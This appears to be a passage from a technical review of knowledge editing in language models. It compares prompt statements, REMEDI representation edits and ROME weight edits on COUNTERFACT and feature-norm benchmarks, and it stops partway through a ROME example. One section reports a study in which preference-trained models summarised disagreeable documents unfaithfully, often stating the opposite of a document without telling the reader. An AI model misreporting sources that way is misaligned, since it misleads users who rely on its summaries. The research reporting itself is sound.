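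A single plain sentence in the prompt is now usually enough to make the leading models give the answer it states. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the false sentence, these models answered only 46–62% of the questions correctly, so often there was no correct memory to override. But they followed the sentence at least 97% of the time even for the most famous subjects. Llama 4 Maverick followed it less often, 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 72% for famous ones.

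Models follow the false sentence less often once they have given their own answer. When the sentence came in the next message, as a new source that disagreed, Claude followed it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. For famous subjects, both followed it about 71% of the time. An explicit instruction has a larger effect than any of these factors. All five models in the study gave the document's answer practically every time when told to use only the document, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave it only 6–12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

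Smaller open models are less reliable at using facts stated in the prompt. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that a false passage changed a Llama model's answers on 46% of about 5,900 questions, a Mistral model's on 54% and a Gemma model's on 42%. The prompts did not tell the models to trust the passage.

The wording of the false statement matters too. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways and tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted only facts the model had right beforehand. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" worked better than average, as did formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with children. Hedged statements and reports of someone else's belief worked worse.

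Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false statements less than smaller ones, as Fouilhé and colleagues did across 31 models. They suggest that larger models may have stronger memories. The Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions showed no such decline. So a stronger model isn't necessarily better at using a new fact from its prompt, even though the leading commercial models nearly always use a fact stated in a plain sentence.

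### Where failures remain

Prompts can fail when they state claims that conflict with the model's knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a given passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when the two agreed. An implausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. The models had little trouble copying a sentence from such a passage, so they could find the information. For plausible contradictions, repeating the passage several times helped about as much as adding an explanation of why it was right.

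This result seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata, which found near-perfect compliance under a similar instruction. But each of those prompts contained only one short sentence, with a wrong name of the same kind as the correct one, such as another director, and few of the prompts were absurd.

The same problem appears in summarising, where the model's own opinion shouldn't matter. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models believe. Many of the claims concerned health, science or social groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents that agreed and 66.7% of those that disagreed. The same model accepted a false sentence about a film 99.1% of the time. When it reasoned step by step before summarising, it was faithful to only 10.3% of the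 documents that disagreed, and often treated them as parody or fiction.

Training on human preferences or similar judgements is part of the cause. Zahraei and colleagues compared Tulu 3 70B, an open model, before and after training on pairs of better and worse responses. On safety-related documents with disagreeable claims, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that stated the opposite of the document without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

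A model is often right to ignore a claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models questions together with a claim that contradicted the answer they would otherwise give. The claim was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 is therefore much harder both to mislead and to correct than Sonnet 5. Instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

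A representation edit might avoid some of these failures, because it adds no statement to the text that the model could treat as implausible or attribute to an unreliable source. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

Long, complicated contexts cause a different kind of failure. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks built around new or altered material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, with inputs averaging about 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%. The grading was strict, since a solution had to meet every criterion for its task, about 17 on average. Newer models probably do better.

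The ten models ignored information in the context in 55–66% of their failed solutions and misapplied it in 60–66%, and many solutions had both errors. REMEDI would help little here because each edit gives one subject one attribute, while these tasks require applying many connected rules at once.

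## Overwriting known facts about famous subjects

GPT-J had no information about Anita, so the edit only had to supply an occupation. Editing where GPT-J places London Bridge is harder, because the model already places it in London and the edit has to override that. Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI on such subjects with the COUNTERFACT dataset.

### One record, five scores

Meng and colleagues built COUNTERFACT to be harder than earlier benchmarks, in which the model often already gave the new answer a fairly high probability. Each of its 21,919 records replaces the object of a true fact with another of the same kind. For example, one record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

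An edit passes the *efficacy* test if, after the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara. The edit can pass even when another word is more likely than both, for example if the model gives Glasgow 2%, Ankara 1% and "the" 30%.

The *neighbourhood* score measures whether an edit affects other subjects. Each record has ten prompts about other subjects that share the old fact, such as the football club Gençlerbirliği and the news channel TRT Haber, which are also in Ankara. An edit to the university's location should not change where the model places them.

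For *consistency*, the model continues prompts that only hint at the fact, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". The score compares the continuation with Wikipedia articles about subjects that really are in Glasgow, giving rare words more weight, so it rewards text that fits the new fact. For example, after an edit moved the headquarters of the fashion house Versace from Milan to London, GPT-J wrote that the building was surrounded by the Grosvenor House, the Berkeley and the Savoy, all London hotels. When the prompt stated the new location instead, GPT-J named a restaurant in central Milan.

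*Fluency* measures how varied the text is, using the entropy of its word pairs and word triples:

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

For pairs, f(k) is pair k's share of all pairs in the text. Five different words in a row form four different pairs, which gives log₂ 4 = 2. The same word five times in a row forms the same pair four times, which gives 0. After an edit that made the footballer Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback, GPT-J came close to the second case when it described his greatest strength as "quarterback quarterback quarterback" and so on. The published scores combine pairs and triples and appear to be multiplied by 100.

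Finally, *essence* compares the model's completions of "Gazi University is" before and after the edit, using the same word-based similarity as consistency. The model should still describe Gazi University as a university after the edit changes its headquarters.

### The edit against the prompt

The prefix prompt in this experiment was a single statement of the new fact, worded differently from the test prompt, and REMEDI computed its edit vector from the same statement. *Subject replacement* swaps the subject's name for that of something that really has the new attribute, for instance Harrods for the Versace headquarters. Hernandez and colleagues treat replacement as a realistic upper bound on consistency and fluency because the model runs unedited on ordinary text. Fine-tuning and ROME are weight edits.

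The first row below comes from Meng and colleagues, who scored the unedited GPT-J on 2,000 records. Higher is better in every column.

| Method on GPT-J | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Fluency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 83.0 | 29.8 | 621.8 | not measured |
| Prefix prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 591.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject replacement | 79.9 | 100 | 33.0 | 613.3 | 7.5 |
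| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 598.8 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 620.1 | 27.0 |

The prompt fails to rank the new answer above the original in about one record in five, while REMEDI fails in about one in 55. REMEDI also works on facts that GPT-J had right before the edit. Its efficacy was 98.0 on the 4,184 of 5,000 test records in which GPT-J initially ranked the true answer above a false one. The prompt probably did worse on these records than its average suggests. If it succeeded in all of the other 816, where GPT-J didn't initially rank the true answer higher, it succeeded in only 76% of the 4,184.

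REMEDI's efficacy is 98.2, compared with only 79.9 for replacement, which uses subjects that really have the attribute, as Harrods really is in London. Replacement presumably scores lower because GPT-J hasn't learned all such facts. REMEDI therefore makes GPT-J prefer a false answer about the edited subject more reliably than GPT-J prefers the true answer about those subjects. This would fit the great length of the COUNTERFACT edit vectors, which may encode the attribute more strongly than GPT-J's ordinary representations do.

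The prompt keeps more of the subject intact than REMEDI does, with an essence score of 40.5 against 24.8. Replacing the subject gives a rough floor for this score, since a description of Harrods should have little in common with one of the Versace headquarters. REMEDI's score is about halfway between that floor and the prompt's.

Part of the prompt's lead in essence may come from its failures, because GPT-J scores well on essence when it ignores the statement and describes the subject as before. But the failures measured by the efficacy test can't explain the whole gap. If the 80.2% of prompts that succeeded had averaged only 24.8 on essence, like REMEDI, the other 19.8% would have had to average 104 to bring the overall score to 40.5, and the maximum is 100. GPT-J may also ignore the statement more often in free text than in the efficacy test, which would account for more of the gap.

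Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, without the weight edits. All the neighbourhood scores were again 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Consistency | Fluency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Prefix prompt | 84 | 24 | 594.1 | 39 |
| GPT2-XL | Subject replacement | 75 | 33 | 609.3 | 8 |
| GPT2-XL | REMEDI | 97 | 32 | 597.0 | 28 |
| Llama-2-13b | Prefix prompt | 84 | 17 | 557.0 | 41 |
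| Llama-2-13b | Subject replacement | 86 | 30 | 591.8 | 6 |
| Llama-2-13b | REMEDI | 98 | 25 | 550.5 | 29 |

In all three models, the edit has higher efficacy and the prompt has higher essence. Model size makes little difference to either.

GPT2-XL does surprisingly well with the prompt, succeeding 84% of the time. In the occupation experiment, it identified the right occupation from a sentence in the prompt only 7.9% of the time. The COUNTERFACT statement contains the answer word itself, and that word only has to outrank one alternative, so a model can pass this test by copying the word without using much of the statement's meaning.

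### Knock-on changes and damage

A good edit should also change some other facts about the subject. If Gazi University were in Glasgow, it would probably teach in English. Essence doesn't distinguish such a reasonable consequence from an error, because both change the words in the description. The generated texts are more informative than the Essence score.

One edit gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler the attribute "domain of activity is opera". GPT-J then described him as an opera composer who was born in Venice and studied in Rome. With the same statement in the prompt instead, it still described him as the most prolific mathematician of the 18th century. The edit was meant to change his profession, but it also changed his birthplace. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the Italian birthplace makes some sense, since opera is more strongly associated with Italy than with Switzerland,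 where Euler was born. Italy would be a good guess for an unknown composer, but an opera composer can be Swiss, so the new profession was no reason to change a fact about Euler that the model may well have known.

Other edits worked better. An earlier version of the paper by Hernandez and colleagues includes one that made beef bourguignon Canadian. GPT-J then called it a Canadian dish, a stew of beef, potatoes, carrots and onions, so the edit changed the dish's origin but not the kind of food it was. After an edit that attributed Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 to Google, GPT-J called it the default browser on Android, which makes sense for a Google browser. Prompting failed in both cases, and GPT-J still described a French dish and a Microsoft browser.

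Three of the failures on famous subjects go wrong in different ways:

- **Wiener schnitzel, from Japan.** GPT-J described a Japanese anime series. A dish can come from Japan and still be a dish, so here the edit destroyed the subject's identity.
- **London, whose twin city is Munich.** GPT-J wrote that London is a city in Munich and also the capital of Munich. The edit conveyed the object, Munich, and lost the relation.
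- ***My Name Is Earl*, released on CBS.** GPT-J called it a CBS series that aired from 1972 to 1973. The real show began on NBC in 2005, and a change of network is no reason to move it back three decades.

In the London case, as with the repeated "quarterback", the edit seems to have carried the answer word over to the subject. REMEDI's training rewards the word "Munich" after a prompt about twin cities but doesn't penalise it after "London is a city in".

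It is less certain that the edit changed the air dates. Hernandez and colleagues note that GPT-J may never have learned the correct facts about many COUNTERFACT subjects, and they don't show what it wrote about this series before the edit. They also don't report how often each kind of failure occurs, so we can't tell from the examples whether schnitzel or bourguignon is the more typical case.

When the prompt does work, it can revise the subject more precisely than the edit does. Given a prompt saying that the chemist Dimitri Mendeleyev works in psychology, GPT-J described a Russian psychologist with a professorship in Moscow. After the edit, it described a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, which got the field wrong and lost the connection to Russia.

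Weight edits can damage a subject's identity too. Meng and colleagues call this *essence drift*. After they used ROME to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT2-XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They found that GPT-J preserved the identity of edited subjects better. After the same edit, it still treated *Sonic Drift 2* as a game.

The essence scores on GPT-J don't show that REMEDI does less of this damage than the weight edits. REMEDI scores 24.8, slightly below ROME's 27.0 and fine-tuning's 28.6, although Hernandez and colleagues write in the caption to their results that it preserves most original features of the subject. Only replacement, which discards the subject altogether, scores lower. A score of 24.8 doesn't mean that a quarter of the features survive, because two descriptions of the same subject can use different words. The paper gives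 no score for two descriptions by the unedited model, which would show how high essence can realistically go.

Fine-tuning's result also shows that essence is a crude measure. Fine-tuning scores highest on essence of the three editing methods, even though its text is very repetitive (fluency 381.3).

### How comparable the scores are

The neighbourhood column seems to mix two scales. Meng and colleagues count how often the model gives the true answer about a neighbouring subject the higher probability. The unedited GPT-J scores 83.0 on this scale, so a method that left the neighbours unchanged would also score 83.0. Hernandez and colleagues define the score by how often predictions about neighbours change, so an unedited model scores 100. Yet their figure for ROME, 79.1, is almost the same as the 78.9 that Meng and colleagues report on the first scale.

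Hernandez and colleagues claim in the text that ROME changes facts about related subjects about 21% of the time, but most of those 21 points are probably mistakes that GPT-J makes without any edit. ROME's net effect is closer to a four-point drop, though more answers than that may have become wrong if others became right. Fine-tuning does real damage by either measure, lowering the score from 83 to about 10.

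REMEDI gets its neighbourhood score of 100 by design, since the neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. A harder test would put both subjects in one text, edit the first and ask about the second. Later tokens could then attend to the edited vector, which might change the answer about the second subject.

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) is one of the works that apply that harder test to prompts. It puts the new fact directly before the neighbour's question, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". A prefix prompt scores 100 only if the operator removes the statement whenever the question concerns something else. In a long conversation, the statement would normally stay.

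Consistency and fluency are also hard to compare between the representation edits and the weight edits. In the earlier version of the paper, Hernandez and colleagues report a fluency of 486.0 for REMEDI and 493.2 for the prompt. In the final version, REMEDI scores 598.8, slightly above the prompt's 591.4, but the figures for ROME and fine-tuning are unchanged. The higher scores are probably due to a change in how tokens were chosen. The final evaluations sample from the five most likely tokens at each step, which makes repetition less likely than always taking the top one.

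The prompt's consistency of 21.6 is lower than the 29.8 that Meng and colleagues measured with no edit. Stating a fact is unlikely to make the text fit that fact less well, so the two teams probably generated or scored their texts differently. This may also explain part of ROME's lead over REMEDI in consistency, 43.0 against 33.6. The comparison between REMEDI and the prompt is more reliable, with REMEDI leading by 11 to 12 points in both versions.

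Some essence scores also changed between versions. The prompt's score fell from 48.0 to 40.5 and replacement's from 9.2 to 7.5, while REMEDI's stayed at 24.8, perhaps because nobody recomputed it. The prompt has a large lead in both versions.

Efficacy is comparable across the methods but lenient, because it counts any win for the new answer, however narrow. Meng and colleagues also report the average margin between the new and old answers. In the unedited GPT-J, the old answer leads by only 7.2 percentage points, so an edit can often succeed by moving a small amount of probability. When Meng and colleagues reworded the question, a weight edit called MEND still made the new answer win 53.6% of the time on GPT-J, but with an average margin of 11.0 points. ROME won 99.1% of the time with an average margin of 74.1 points. Hernandez and colleagues give no margins for REMEDI, so we can't tell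 whether its efficacy of 98.2 reflects wins as decisive as ROME's or narrower ones.

### A stronger prompt

As in the occupation experiment, REMEDI had training examples and the prompt did not. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attribute also appeared in those training examples. Hernandez and colleagues also used some of the test records to choose which layer REMEDI edits, but there were too few layers to choose from for this to have raised the scores much.

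The prompt also had no instruction to accept the new fact. Its wording came from the dataset's templates and was sometimes clumsy, as in "Wiener schnitzel, from Japan". REMEDI received the same text, but it had been trained on thousands of similar phrases.

Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, tested better prompts on 1,000 COUNTERFACT records. One prompt puts 32 demonstrations before the new fact. Some demonstrations show the model using a new fact to answer a reworded question, and others show it leaving unrelated facts unchanged. Another prompt replaces the demonstrations with up to ten special tokens on each side of the new fact. Youssef and colleagues trained the vectors of these tokens on 800 records so that the model would respond to them as it does to the demonstrations.

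Their results for GPT-J use the neighbourhood scale of Meng and colleagues, and the statement stays in the prompt when the question is about a neighbour:

| Prompt on GPT-J | New answer wins, same wording | New answer wins, reworded question | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 17.1 | 19.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain statement | 95.9 | 87.9 | 53.4 |
| Statement with 32 demonstrations | 100 | 97.3 | 76.5 |
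| Statement between trained tokens | 99.9 | 98.4 | 81.3 |

The middle column is closest to REMEDI's efficacy test, where the statement and the question are also worded differently. In that column, the demonstrations almost match REMEDI's 98.2 and the trained tokens equal it. The test records differ, so a one-point difference isn't meaningful. But much of REMEDI's 18-point lead over the prompt seems to come from comparing a trained method with an untrained one. Even the plain statement scores higher here than the 80.2 that Hernandez and colleagues measured for the prompt, perhaps because the records and wording differ.

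The last column shows the side effects of leaving a plain statement in the prompt. When GPT-J is told that one building is in Rome, it often places the building's neighbours there too, and the neighbourhood score falls by 29 points. The plain statement also lowers the score in newer models, from 85.5 to 36.7 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 89.4 to 49.4 with Llama 3 8B. Demonstrations recover most of the loss, and the trained tokens recover nearly all of it.

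Demonstrations can also do worse than this. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two small models trained to follow instructions, and demonstrations succeeded only 78% of the time in one of its tests. Someone also has to write a new set of demonstrations for each fact. On Qwen2.5-7B, Youssef and colleagues measured an average of 959 tokens for a prompt with demonstrations and 58 for one with trained tokens. Training those tokens took more than 15 hours, so the shorter prompt loses one of the main advantages prompts have over REMEDI.

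Youssef and colleagues did not measure essence. A prompt that makes the model accept a false fact 98% of the time might also make it describe schnitzel as an anime more often than a plain statement does.

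## Adding features to everyday concepts

Hernandez and colleagues gave common nouns such as "olive" new features and measured how the probabilities of other features changed. An olive made of metal, for example, would probably also be shiny, and it would be inedible. The Euler and schnitzel edits also changed more than one fact, but they were single examples with no standard for what should have changed. Psychologists have collected data on which features people associate with everyday things, and these data can serve as a standard.

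### Which features go together

The McRae norms are a collection of features that people listed for 541 everyday concepts, such as olives, airplanes and spiders. They include 2,526 different features, such as "is green" and "is made of metal". About thirty people described each concept, and the norms give the share of them who listed each feature.

*A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) points out that the norms cover only concrete nouns and that most of the values are zero. A zero doesn't mean the feature is false, because people tend to list what distinguishes one thing from another. Someone describing a spoon has little reason to write that it is inedible.

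Hernandez and colleagues used these shares to estimate how likely something with feature f₁ is to have feature f₂ as well. By definition, this is

p(f₂ | f₁) = p(f₁, f₂) / p(f₁)

To get the numerator from separate shares for each feature, they assumed that the two features are independent within a concept, so that p(f₁, f₂ | c) = p(f₁ | c) p(f₂ | c). They also treated all concepts as equally likely. Their final formula is

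p(f₂ | f₁) = (1 / N) Σ p(f₁ | c) p(f₂ | c)

The sum is over all concepts c, and N is the number of concepts for which at least one person listed f₁. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that people listed "is made of metal" for only three concepts:

| Concept | Share listing "is made of metal" | Share listing "is shiny" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Bucket | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
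| Tractor | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.46, and dividing by 3 gives about 0.15.

The independence assumption affects this result. Of 30 people, 24 listed metal for the spoon and 15 listed shiny. If the two were independent, 12 people would have listed both, but the true number could be anywhere from 9 to 15.

Dividing by N also makes the result lower than a true conditional probability. Under the same assumptions, the denominator should be the sum of the shares for metal, 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8, which gives 0.26 instead of 0.15. Both denominators rank the features that go with metal in the same order, but dividing by N gives lower values when fewer people list the added feature. It is safer to read the result as a score for how strongly two features go together.

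### What the edits changed

Hernandez and colleagues kept the pairs of features that scored above 0.1 and matched each pair with a random concept that had neither feature. They used REMEDI to insert one feature and tested a word from the other. The word was "eating" for "is used for eating" but "grows" for "grows on trees", presumably because "trees" would be too easy to guess.

They then measured the change in probability for three groups of features. *Correlated* features go with the added one, *original* features are those that people listed for the concept, and *random* features have no connection with the edit. If f* is the added feature, the change for another feature f is

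Δp = p(f | c, f*) − p(f | c)

They also calculated how closely GPT-J's probabilities correlate with the human data. For a correlated feature, the human value is its co-occurrence score with the added feature. For an original feature, it is the share of people who listed that feature for the unedited concept.

The table gives the average change in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

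| | No edit | Prefix prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated features: change | – | 0.4 (0.7) | 7.1 (5.2) |
| Correlated features: correlation with people | .11 | .16 | .29 |
| Original features: change | – | 0.0 (1.7) | 0.5 (3.6) |
| Original features: correlation with people | .26 | .25 | .19 |
| Random features: change | – | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.9) |

REMEDI raises the probabilities of correlated features far more than the prompt does, while those of random features hardly change. The edit also brings GPT-J's probabilities closer to the human scores, but the correlation is still only .29. The human scores therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the probabilities, up from about 1% without an edit.

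In one example, Hernandez and colleagues gave seven concepts the feature "is used for chopping wood". Afterward, features related to chopping wood had high probabilities, while the concepts' original features and random features had lower ones.

### Why the average for original features is near zero

Original features rise by only 0.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3.6, so many individual features must have changed by more than the average suggests. For example, if five features changed by +5, +4, 0, −3 and −3.5 points, the standard deviation would be about 3.5, but the mean would be only 0.5 because the rises and falls nearly cancel out. Hernandez and colleagues interpret their result this way, suggesting that the edit suppresses features that conflict with the new one, such as "is edible" for a metal olive, and promotes others.

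The mean and standard deviation alone don't show that any feature fell. If 98 of 100 features stayed the same and two rose by 25 points, the mean would again be 0.5 and the standard deviation about 3.5. The prompt also produces a spread of 1.7 points around a mean of zero, so some of the variation doesn't depend on REMEDI.

Even if some of the original features did weaken, we would need to know which ones. A metal olive should stop being edible, but it could still be small and green. An average over all the original features can't show whether the edit weakened features that no longer apply or ones that still do.

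The drop in correlation from .26 to .19 is ambiguous for the same reason. The human data describe ordinary olives, so a perfect edit to a metal olive would probably lower the correlation too. The prompt keeps the correlation at .25 but also changes little else.

### Changed relations or primed words

Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the edits change a concept's relations globally rather than simply priming the model to produce particular words. Some evidence supports this. Adding "is made of metal" can't raise the probability of "shiny" just by copying the word, as a COUNTERFACT edit could. The probabilities of random features also change little, so REMEDI doesn't raise the probability of every feature.

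However, the training taught the editor to make correlated features more likely. The 10,000 training and test pairs contain 20,000 mentions of features from a list of only 2,526, so each feature appears about eight times on average. The editor could have learned that a metal edit should make "shiny", "hard" and "heavy" more likely for any concept. That would still be priming, but with a longer list of words. It would work well on this test because the correlated features depend on the added feature, not on whether the subject is an olive or a spider.

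The prefix prompt had no such training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with a trained prompt in *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts*. Their method uses a small trained network to convert the model's representation of the statement into three vectors, then puts these before the question in place of the statement's words. The network is trained on the same kind of examples as REMEDI. The table shows the average probability of the tested words, with correlated features labeled "related".

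| | GPT-J: related | GPT-J: original | GPT2-XL: related | GPT2-XL: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.4% | 3% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Plain prompt | 1% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Trained prompt | 21% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| REMEDI | 27% | 17% | 25% | 14% |

Training explains much of REMEDI's lead over the plain prompt on GPT-J, where training the prompt closes about three-quarters of the gap, but little of it on GPT2-XL, where it closes only about an eighth. The two models have identical figures for related features with the plain prompt, and again with no statement, so the table may contain a copying error.

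Cai and colleagues found that REMEDI raised the probability of original features by 14 points on GPT-J, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had earlier measured a rise of 0.5 points. The share of original features with a probability above 1% hardly changed, from 43% to 44%, so a minority of features must have become much more likely. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that REMEDI has not properly incorporated the new information. The rise in related features is also several times larger than Hernandez and colleagues found, so the two teams probably trained the editor differently or tested different words.

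Neither experiment shows whether the model would conclude that a metal olive is inedible. "Shiny" could gain seven points while "edible" remained more likely, and the model might then describe the olive as both shiny and edible. The norms are also poorly suited to testing this inference, because people rarely list what a thing can't do.

### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would train the prompt and the editor on the same examples and keep some features out of the training data. If metal were left out, the editor couldn't rely on a learned list of metal-related words. The test should also make the same edit to different concepts. Changing a plastic cup to metal shouldn't affect its use for drinking, but changing an olive to metal should remove its use as food. If both edits changed the same words by the same amounts, priming would be the simpler explanation.

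The questions could test reasoning by using made-up properties, as Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) did in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are daxable. Because "daxable" is an invented word, a model can't have learned that it goes with corgis. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters correctly favoured yes for members of the category and no for other things in 79–90% of cases. On control questions about a different invented property from the one in the statement, the models correctly favoured no in 83–98% of cases.

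Rodriguez and colleagues did not edit any concepts, but their design would be easy to adapt. After adding the feature "metal" to a model's concept of olives, a researcher could tell the model that metal things are daxable and ask whether olives are. A list of words that usually go with metal wouldn't help the model answer, because "daxable" is an invented word.

Similarity would still be a problem. The models were more likely to answer yes when two things were alike, with correlations of .59 to .68 for a similarity measure based on human judgements. Bees are very similar to birds on this measure, though they aren't birds. If an edit made an olive's representation resemble a spoon's, the model might call the olive daxable because of that resemblance. The test would therefore need comparison objects that resemble metal things but aren't metal, such as a silver-coloured plastic fork.

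### Later experiments on concept features

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of training on correlated features. For each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between the models' representations of the two words in each pair. This gave one direction per scale, without training on which scales go together. They then added a direction to the representation of a word such as "piano" and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales, for example as soft or hard.

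The edits also affected other scales, and the effects were larger when the two scales' directions were more alike. Kozlowski and Boutyline measured how alike the directions were with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These similarities closely matched the correlations between the scales in a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words. An edit can therefore change associated features in a human-like pattern even when nobody has trained the editor to do this. The edits were small, a third of the length of the word's representation, whereas REMEDI's edit vectors for the McRae norms were very long.

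This supports part of Hernandez and colleagues' conclusion, but the changes may reflect associations that don't make sense for a particular word. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, made similar edits to the raw token vectors of Gemma 3 models. In one of their examples, making "winter" more beautiful also made the model rate it as kinder. People often rate beautiful things as kind, but a beautiful winter can still be harsh. Both studies averaged the side effects over many words, so their main results don't show whether the effects suited each word.

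The effects also vary greatly with the model. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the same relative edit had about a tenth of the effect on Llama 3.1 70B that it had on Llama 3.2 3B. The effect was smaller on the scale they edited as well as on the others, so the larger model seems less sensitive to the edit overall, not just less prone to side effects.

Weight edits can have the opposite problem, changing how a model defines a concept without changing what follows from the definition. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced ConceptEdit, a benchmark that replaces a concept's definition and checks whether the model still classifies the old examples as instances of the concept. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tested ROME on this benchmark and found that the edited model generally still classified them that way.

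## Writing the edit into the model's weights

A REMEDI edit disappears when the run ends. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) makes a similar but lasting change. It finds a vector at the subject's last token that leads the model to the new answer, then alters one MLP matrix so that the model produces this vector by itself whenever the subject's name appears.

### Tracing a fact to the subject's name

Meng and colleagues chose the place to edit with *causal tracing*, which hides the subject from the model and then tests which hidden representations bring the answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

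1. The model processes the prompt normally and favours "Seattle". The program saves every hidden representation.
2. The program adds random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but restores one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried much of the missing information.

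Across 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP updates at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention updates only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the later MLP updates at their noisy values, restoring a vector from the lowest layers no longer helped, so the middle MLP sublayers seem to retrieve the fact. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, but by then the model has nearly formed its answer.

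Meng and colleagues also tried edits at other tokens and layers of GPT2-XL, and again the subject's last token in the middle layers worked best. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found differences between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where editing works. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there.

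### Storing a new value under the subject's key

ROME changes only W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP sublayer. It treats W as a memory in which the input vector k is a *key* that identifies the subject and the product Wk is a *value* that contains the subject's attributes.

To make the model place London Bridge in Arizona, ROME first computes the model's key for "London Bridge". The key varies a little with the words before the name, so ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "London Bridge" and averages the resulting keys to get k\*.

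Next, it searches for a new value, v\*. The program replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z to lower this loss:

L(z) = −log p(new answer) + D(p_edited ‖ p_original)

The first term rewards "Arizona" as the continuation of the fact prompt, averaged over versions of the prompt with random text in front. The second is the penalty for changing the model's basic description of the subject, here its predictions after "London Bridge is a".

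No weight has changed at this point. The model adds the MLP's output to the hidden representation, so replacing Wk\* with v\* has the same effect as adding the vector

v = v\* − Wk\*

This search is itself a representation edit at the subject, and v is its edit vector.

The last step makes the edit permanent. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for the key k\* and otherwise changes the stored values as little as possible. If the columns of K are the keys already in use and the columns of V are their values, the problem is to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. It has an exact solution:

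Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C = KKᵀ records which directions the keys tend to point in. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by the edit vector times the number

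s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Other subjects are safe from the edit at this layer only if their s(k) is close to zero.

### How an edit spills over to other subjects

Suppose that keys had only two numbers, that London Bridge's key was (1, 0), and that Tower Bridge had the related key (0.6, 0.8). Let C be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Then:

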